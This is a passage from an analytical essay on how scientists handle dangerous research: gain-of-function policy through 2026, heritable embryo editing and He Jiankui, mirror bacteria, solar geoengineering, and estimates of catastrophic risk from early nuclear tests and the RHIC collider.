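The scientist who described that review would speak only anonymously, for fear of a public backlash. A flu researcher in 2012 might have worried about angry colleagues, but by 2024 Congress was also paying attention, as were millions of people who suspected that research like this had caused a pandemic.

Covid-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, where the institute that received the NIH money is located. Most scientists still think the virus passed to people from animals. Several American government agencies, including the CIA, consider a laboratory accident more likely, but with low or moderate confidence. The Chinese government has not cooperated with investigators, and the origin of the virus may never be known.

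A letter in *The Lancet* stated in early 2020 that scientists overwhelmingly concluded that the virus came from wildlife. Fauci and Collins had also taken part in private discussions in which scientists acknowledged that it might have leaked from a laboratory. The public learned of these discussions more than a year later, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Scientists often consider an idea privately and then reject it, so the discussions don't prove a cover-up. But Fauci's and Collins's agencies had funded research at the laboratory under suspicion, which was a good reason for the two men to be more open than usual.

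Politicians joined the argument. Florida passed a law against gain-of-function research in 2023. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed letting a board appointed by the president veto risky federally funded research, and his bill cleared a Senate committee in September 2024 with support from both parties. New critics also appeared among scientists, including Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who helped found the campaign Biosafety Now in 2023. He thought measured critics such as Lipsitch were insiders whose proposals were designed not to hinder research. Nickels said he and his allies were yelling because they believed that research had killed millions of people and that nothing had changed.

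Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, said that many of her colleagues had become afraid to speak in public. People slandered them on social media and told them they should be dead. In 2024 two of the critics, Nickels and his Rutgers colleague Richard Ebright, faced a conduct complaint at their university over online attacks on other academics. Nickels disputed the allegations and said that scientists had been abusive to him too.

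Researchers could also lose their funding. In May 2024 the Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's grants and proposed barring the organization from federal funding, after members of Congress from both parties criticized its failure to meet reporting requirements. Two years later there were reports that the health department might restrict Baric's access to federal funds. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) responded that such an extreme step required clear evidence of serious wrongdoing and an investigation free of political influence. Neither case was clearly retaliation for speaking out, but both would give virologists reason to keep quiet about any connection with Wuhan.

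### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for enhanced pandemic germs. More studies would need special review, but fewer than many scientists had feared after an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would not get details about the risky projects.

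The policy never took effect. Universities had prepared to follow it from May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Some researchers welcomed the order, including Lipsitch, though he was cautious. Others warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

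The warning soon looked justified. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. Some of the suspended projects were studies of antibodies.

The replacement came about ten months late. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research at all. Research falls under the ban if it meets both of these conditions:

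- It aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's effect, or recreating an extinct germ.
- It could have serious consequences for society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture.

Creating mirror organisms counts as one of the harmful outcomes. If a project might meet the definition, a single independent board must review it and confirm that it does not. Researchers must certify their own judgment in writing before they apply for funding. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognize and report such a result could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

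In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A ban is simpler than the old reviews and would not depend on an anonymous committee. But under a footnote to the definition of the banned research, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to new medicines against the possible harm. People will therefore still argue about risks and benefits when they decide what the ban covers.

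Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive," depending on how officials applied it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. ASM called the difference between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research ambiguous and noted the high penalties. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, was milder in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He saw the policy as a step toward raising standards abroad, but wanted the United States to invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking bans on useful work.

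In the autumn, researchers were still waiting for agencies to explain how they would apply the policy, which gave them 120 days to do so in one passage and 180 in another. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed the flagged projects as paused until the NIH set its own requirements. Pandora Report (2026) announced that two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, had meanwhile drafted their own guidance and asked colleagues to improve it. The NIH was also proposing to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from the aftermath of Asilomar, with a policy covering all biological hazards.

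The ban applies only to federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop everyone else. It also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Fifteen years after the ferret experiments, specialists still could not agree on what counted as dangerous. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments that would help bird flu adapt to mammals. Some security experts found this alarming, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought that much of it resembled ordinary virology with mutations already found in nature.

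### Did the virologists bring this on themselves?

Mills argues that virologists lost because they treated a political question as a technical one. In his view, experts can inform the decision about how much danger the public should bear for the sake of knowledge, but they can't settle it. Yet virologists argued about it in journals and government workshops, where a better risk estimate could seem enough to decide it. Most people had never heard of gain-of-function research before Covid-19. Mills thinks that if virologists had defended it in public earlier, they would have had to compromise but might have won a more lasting policy.

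He is right about the question, because virology can show how a virus spreads but not how much risk to strangers a better vaccine would justify. The record also supports his complaint about insularity. An anonymous committee judged the most sensitive proposals, and the NIH's leaders discussed a possible laboratory leak in private.

Mills's explanation of the defeat is less convincing. Virologists kept the argument mostly among experts for eight years after the ferret papers, and in that time won at least as often as they lost. Their position collapsed after a pandemic that by Mills's figure killed 27 million people, widespread suspicion that a laboratory had caused it, and a change of president. Mills accepts that partisanship and disinformation played a part. Lipsitch and his allies had also argued in journals and workshops, so insularity cannot explain why one group of experts did worse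 than the other. An earlier public debate might have ended the research sooner.

Many virologists would say that they lost to fear and bad information. In early 2023 dozens of them wrote in the *Journal of Virology* that congressional hearings could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement" and that restrictive laws would leave the country less able to fight new viruses. Goodrum thinks the bills are based on a mistake, because a laboratory leak is possible but not probable. Gronvall adds that the viruses evolving in nature are far more dangerous than the research that worries politicians. The suspended tuberculosis projects are good evidence for the virologists' case, since they show that politicians can also misjudge which research to restrict.

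But the virologists' answer mostly concerns the years after 2020, when it was too late for a calm discussion. The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, backed recombinant DNA research in 1977, when nobody was blaming that research for millions of deaths. Virologists had a similar chance for calm discussion between 2012 and 2019, but they used it mainly to argue with one another.

Some of the old opponents have since found a common cause. Evans, a bioethicist, wrote the first draft of the Cambridge group's statement while staying at Lipsitch's house in 2014. After Trump's election in 2024, Evans suggested that the group make peace with Scientists for Science so that the two groups could oppose Paul's bill together.

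## Does a consensus against a line of research hold?

Virologists never came close to agreeing that nobody should enhance flu viruses. Geneticists did agree, at least in public, that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited human embryo. An international summit called doing so irresponsible in December 2015, but less than three years later a scientist in China announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Biologists have since reached a similar agreement about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build.

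### Edits that children inherit

When doctors edit the blood cells of someone with sickle cell disease, the patient's children don't inherit the change. An embryo starts as a single cell, and its cells copy their DNA, including any edits, each time they divide. Some of those cells later give rise to eggs or sperm, so the person can pass the edits on to children and grandchildren. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

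CRISPR, which researchers turned into an editing tool in 2012, made it easy to try editing embryos. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place. If it cuts after the embryo has begun to divide, the edit may end up in only some of its cells, and a test on a few cells can't show what the rest contain.

Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease don't need embryo editing, because a clinic can test several embryos and implant a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, about three in four embryos won't have the disease. But if both parents have the disease, every embryo inherits two faulty copies, so there is no healthy one to implant. Such couples are rare but may become more common as treatments improve, since patients treated by editing their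 blood or liver cells can still pass on the original mutation, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

Two groups of scientists called for restraint in March 2015. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues asked researchers to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. They feared that a public backlash would hurt treatments for existing patients. The second group, writing in *Science*, included the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna as well as David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had organized the Asilomar conference forty years earlier. This group wanted to discourage only attempts to make gene-edited babies.

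Their narrower position prevailed at the December summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired. The organizers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), encouraged laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The organizers wrote that it would be irresponsible to go further "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application." Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* noted that the organizers had called for neither a ban nor a moratorium. They left regulation to each country and did not assign anyone to decide when society had reached a consensus.

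In 2017 a committee of the American academies went further and concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, appears to have taken this as encouragement.

### The people who knew about He

He Jiankui used CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. The fathers in his study had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics could already protect such couples' children by washing the sperm, so the embryos had little to gain. Data he later presented suggested that one twin still had a working copy of the gene, and that neither had the exact mutation that protects some people naturally.

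The news broke in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, where He defended his work to appalled colleagues. The organizers condemned the work in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but also thought it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

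Several American scientists had known for months. He had once worked in Stephen Quake's laboratory at Stanford, and Quake heard about the plan in 2016. Quake told *The New York Times* that he had called it a terrible idea and, when He didn't listen, had urged him to at least get ethical approval and proper consent. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, scolded He early in 2018 and thought he might have dissuaded him. Craig Mello, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy that April. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, Mello told He that he was risking the child's health and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser to He's company until after the news broke.

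Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was closer to the project. Deem told the Associated Press that he was present when some of the couples gave their consent. His lawyers later denied that he had done any research on human subjects.

The scientists who disapproved had various reasons for keeping quiet. He had spoken to them in confidence, and some hoped they had talked him out of it. He also told people that a hospital ethics committee had approved the project. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged the approval, but an American colleague could hardly have known that. It was also unclear whom to tell, since no international body took such reports. Stanford investigated Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had talked with He at length about ethics, and cleared all three of misconduct.

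The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's work had objected, but mainly to He Jiankui himself. Robert Pollack's private objection had persuaded Berg to hold off in 1971, but He Jiankui sought advice while secretly going ahead. A report in April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception, but it might have prevented a second pregnancy that began later that year and led to a third edited child. In 2021 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommended a confidential way to report unethical or unregistered gene editing.

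### Would a moratorium have helped?

In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and colleagues called for an explicit halt in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. The 18 signatories included Berg and two leading developers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that each country pledge, without a treaty, not to allow any births from edited embryos for a fixed period. They suggested five years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, a country could permit a particular use if it consulted other countries first, established that the medical case was strong enough and found broad support among its own people.

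Four of the twelve organizers of the 2015 summit signed the call for a moratorium, but Doudna, another organizer, did not. She preferred strict regulation because a moratorium seemed to her indefinite and without a route to responsible use. The five-year limit partly addresses her objection. Other critics told BioNews, in *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, that a moratorium would not have deterred He, who had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. Eric Lander, the lead author, replied to skeptics more generally in BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*, saying that since everyone agreed not to go forward, using the word "moratorium" would bring clarity.

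A moratorium probably would not have stopped He, as its critics argued, but it could have affected the people he confided in. Quake and Porteus knew that the norm was strong but its exceptions were vague, and that He said he had approval. If China had publicly pledged to allow no such births, they would have known that no approval could be valid and which government to tell.

Someone who announces a plan is easier to stop. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said openly that he wanted to edit embryos and implant them. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not reported any births. A third summit, in London in 2023, again found heritable editing unacceptable for now. In May 2025 three organizations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

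### Companies that want to edit embryos

A few months later Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur and He's former wife, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency." She had named her company Manhattan Project because, she said, ending genetic disease was as significant as the wartime project. The company soon became Manhattan Genomics. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* lists a prominent fertility doctor and two biologists from a major primate research center among the company's scientific contributors, so Tie, unlike He, was not working at the fringe of the field.

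The company closed in March 2026. Undark (2026) reported that Tie blamed a conflict between its founders, though the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, refers to a "constructive conclusion." Origin Genomics promises to work only in the United States, with an independent ethics board overseeing its research. Two other startups have had similar ambitions. One, Bootstrap Bio, hopes to prevent inherited disease or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). The other, Preventive, has a co-founder who trained in Doudna's laboratory.

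None of them can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. Since 2015, a clause that Congress must renew every year has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would use one. Tie has suggested that state "Right to Try" laws, which give seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, might offer a way around federal rules. The Center for Genetics and Society calls this an end run in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

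The safety argument for waiting may also be getting weaker. In June 2026 scientists reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on human embryos at the one-cell stage. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that some colleagues feared this would "open the floodgates." In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. The 2015 statement encouraged this kind of laboratory research. If the research succeeds, only the second condition, society's agreement, will remain unmet, and the companies can say that they are helping society decide.

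More than ten years after the summit, the only publicly known births from edited embryos are the three from He's project. That is a fairly good record for a statement with no legal force, though laws in many countries also helped.

### Life in the mirror

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, are not interchangeable. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make short pieces of both with the opposite handedness. These could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes evolved to bind natural molecules and are slow to break down mirror-image ones.

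A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such reversed molecules. It cannot evolve from ordinary life, because ordinary life would have to reverse all its molecules at once. Someone would have to build it. Given the right food, it would work as well as its natural counterpart. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are common in the environment and inside animals.

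The same property that makes mirror drugs durable could make a mirror bacterium deadly. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually kills them. It first detects them with chiral receptors, which might not fit mirror molecules. Some immune cells then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which help trigger antibody production. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first dismissed the danger because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered how many earlier steps could fail.

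Outside the body, a mirror bacterium would be immune to the viruses that kill natural bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues said in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

### The biologists who gave up their own plans

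Some of the 38 authors had wanted to build such an organism. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation. Everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026) for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. That year the foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, with the stated aim of building mirror cells and deploying them safely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

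The warning came from outside that group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks, was paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity when he became alarmed about mirror life. In February 2022 he told David Relman, who had been in the minority on the bird flu papers ten years earlier. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists what he had missed, and none of them could tell him. He and the chemist Jack Szostak then gathered a larger group to look for reasons mirror life would be safe.

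Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 funding, said she was embarrassed not to have seen the risk first. Glass, who had spent two decades on synthetic cells, felt ill as he went through the arguments. McCarty and Moorhouse recount in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that Adamala and Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, gave up earlier hopes of helping to create mirror life. These scientists had career reasons to doubt the danger, so their change of mind is better evidence of it than a warning from lifelong critics would be. It isn't proof, since they relied on much of the same analysis.

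The authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones that depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory. Sydney Brenner had promoted this kind of safeguard at Asilomar, but the authors argued that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone could easily remove its weaknesses. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins, but asked for no new limits on mirror drugs or on most research into ordinary synthetic cells.

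Unlike the biologists of 1974, they had time to consult widely. They briefed officials in Washington, London and Singapore before they published. Scientists and ethicists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the American academies held a workshop in September 2025. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not fund work leading to one. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. In July the American government brought mirror organisms under its new research policy. That same month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged officials to start on laws and treaties at once because they take so long.

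Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They could speak only for projects they had heard of, and most geneticists had not heard of He Jiankui's project until November 2018.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas puts mirror organisms at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He expects them to compete badly with natural bacteria. Other skeptics point out that some natural sugars on germs already come in both mirror forms and the immune system recognizes both. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that workshop participants disagreed about the threat, and that one of them noted there was too little evidence to assess it.

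The most detailed challenge comes from ecologists and other modelers. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modeled how mirror organisms would compete for food and concluded that they were highly unlikely to spread widely. The dispute is over whether a mirror bacterium could grow faster than it dies. In a stable population of natural bacteria, the growth rate b equals the death rate, which has two parts: d, from causes that would kill a mirror bacterium too, and p, from viruses, predators and other enemies that it would escape. A mirror bacterium grows more slowly, at rate b′, but dies only at rate d. It therefore spreads if b′ is greater than d, which means that the growth it loses through poor nutrition is smaller than p. If enemies cause half of all deaths, a mirror bacterium could spread while growing only a little more than half as fast as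 its natural competitors.

Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, objected that many of the models leave out predation (p). When the modelers did include a predator, mirror bacteria could often invade. The modelers consider this a special case that applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and her colleagues, several of whom had signed the original warning, reply that viruses and predators are major killers of bacteria in surface water, soil and animals' bodies. Their argument is stronger here, because a model without predation excludes the main advantage they feared mirror bacteria would have, but it doesn't establish how likely an invasion is.

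Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to the proposed limits. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. He wants to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it might produce mirror drugs much faster than chemists can. *Mirror Life*, a blog post on his argument, compares stopping now to banning gene cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin. Adamala and others would stop at the ribosome because they think the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Even Ellington suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

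Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) reports that a bioengineer who co-wrote the warning also worried that it would feed an instinctive fear of biotechnology, though he still thought it better to discuss the danger openly.

### When scientists disagree about doing the research at all

Climate scientists have not reached such an agreement about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere so that instruments could measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected to the whole line of research. The project's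 advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public, and Harvard ended the experiment in 2024 without a launch.

The opponents feared that research would make the deployment of geoengineering more likely and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Nobody thought that the two kilograms of dust would hurt anyone. In January 2022 a group of scholars published an open letter asking governments to rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding, and hundreds of academics eventually signed it. A year later more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, signed a letter supporting research, including small outdoor experiments. Without endorsing deployment, they argued that governments might one day be desperate enough to try geoengineering, and should know beforehand whether it would work and what harm it would do.

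Meanwhile, an American startup, Make Sunsets, launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, and began selling "cooling credits." Mexico responded by announcing a ban. The pressure had stopped a university team that had an advisory committee and planned to publish its data, but it had little influence over a company that had no academic reputation or grant to lose.

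### What makes an agreement hard to keep

He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic, some willing couples and materials that thousands of laboratories already used. Make Sunsets needed little more than balloons and gas. When so many people could do the work, a single one who disagrees can break an agreement, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A mirror bacterium would take several kinds of specialist years of work and a great deal of money, so a handful of funders can prevent it for now. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives estimates of 10 to 30 years before anyone could build one. Progress on mirror molecules will make it cheaper, so the agreement will probably never be easier to keep than it is today.

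Demand also affects whether a consensus holds. Some parents badly want a healthy child who is genetically theirs, and investors will pay to reach them. By contrast, the *Science* article identified few uses for mirror bacteria that chemists couldn't achieve another way. Glass doubts that this will last. In *The Doomsday Organism*, he told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build "completely safe" mirror life and asking everyone to trust it.

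The mirror biologists also gave up less than it first appears. They dropped a distant goal but could keep working on synthetic cells and mirror drugs. The flu researchers of 2012 would have had to abandon experiments that were already producing results. Zhu's position is closer to that of the flu researchers, because the proposed limit on mirror ribosomes would block part of his own research program. His stake is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but he also knows better than most of his critics how hard the next steps are.

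Finally, people need to know what they have agreed not to do. Starting a pregnancy is an unmistakable step, and nobody doubted that He Jiankui had taken it. But the 2015 statement did not make clear when the prohibition would end or who could end it. Scientists broadly agree that nobody should create a living mirror cell, but they disagree about the steps leading up to it. A laboratory could build a mirror ribosome purely to make drugs without breaking any agreement that all sides accept, and its work would leave others much closer to a living mirror cell. Opponents of geoengineering research saw the same danger in a test flight that would have released nothing.

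## Can calculation or experiment settle a dispute about risk?

Nobody can test the rival models of mirror bacteria by releasing the bacteria. Physicists on the American bomb project had the same problem in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If he was right, a test would kill everyone, so they had to rely on calculation. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, however, could test a small version of the accident they feared on mice.

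### Would the air burn?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. A nuclear fire would spread only if each newly heated region of air produced energy faster than it lost it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report dated August 1946. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them.

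The three physicists found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at the worst temperature. The margin was this thin partly because they had deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. Heating enough air to the worst temperature would also take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of bomb material. The first atomic test, in July 1945, split about a kilogram.

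That test took place a year before the report. Hans Bethe had already done reassuring calculations, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to find out. Alexander Zucker, who helped make the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody told the scientists directly why the numbers were wanted. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

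Bethe (1946) compared the bomb with the stars in an article for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air around a bomb reached about a million degrees, he wrote, while the center of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the nuclear fuel lasts for millions of years. He treated this only as supporting evidence, since what physicists knew about temperatures inside stars was itself partly theory.

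None of these calculations yields a probability, so it is hard to explain the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton gave Pearl Buck. Her 1959 article added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less." Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving such a number. He asked Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head." But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article in the three years he lived after it appeared, so Kent infers that he probably did give her the figure. AI Impacts calculates that his limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the population at the time.

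People continued to cite the number, though not always with the same value. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes how Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in 1975 to argue that the danger was real. The Livermore weapons laboratory answered that even unrealistically powerful bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's.

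### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe meant that ignition was impossible if the physics was right. Someone could accept that and still ask how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. The 1946 report left open the distant possibility of some more complicated kind of burning and recommended further work.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this question into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

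P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks careful, so a reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw, and thinks that even if it does, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

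The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Physicists may be more careful than biomedical researchers, but they also make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

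If an estimated risk of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, whereas an estimate of 40% could be far off in either direction. One objection to the formula is that it could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that people should heed less probable warnings when the possible harm is larger, responds to the same objection by recommending that people look at who is raising the concern.

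They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the proof of safety is flawed. Someone who finds a flaw in the proof hasn't shown that the danger is real, and is left with whatever probability they would have assigned without the proof. For an exotic disaster, that could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The formula gives readers reason to doubt a very small estimate, but they can't use it to calculate a better one.

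### Cosmic rays and colliders

The strangelet scare at Brookhaven began with an attempt to reassure the public. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to worries about black holes, mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might make strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. He added that a disaster was not plausible, but the press was more interested in the strangelets.

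Wilczek then joined the committee that reviewed the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, identified four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The lumps would also need a negative charge to attract ordinary nuclei, which a positive charge would repel. The committee thought each condition unlikely.

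It also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei like those in the collider. The Moon has survived about five billion years of cosmic rays, during which some 10²⁸ iron nuclei struck iron on its surface at energies comparable to those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator.

But a collider smashes together two beams moving in opposite directions, so it could leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon would send one off at high speed, and it might break apart before doing any harm. Strangelets might also form only in collisions between gold nuclei, which are rare in cosmic rays. Depending on such assumptions, the committee's upper limit on the risk over ten years ranged from two in a hundred billion to one in a hundred thousand.

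Kent pointed out that the most cautious of these limits allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues had said in the first version of their review that an even weaker limit, about one in ten thousand, left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised review, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version.

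The committee had a reasonable defense. An upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and a weak limit may only mean that no natural process exactly reproduces the experiment. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) did not challenge. Jaffe and colleagues also argued that physics was unlikely to break down in bizarre ways under conditions only slightly different from familiar ones, and that no limit is possible if critics may assume whatever they like. Kent suggested that consistency with radiation safety policy would require a risk below one in a quadrillion a year. If Ord and colleagues are right about how often arguments fail, hardly any safety review could establish that a risk is that low.

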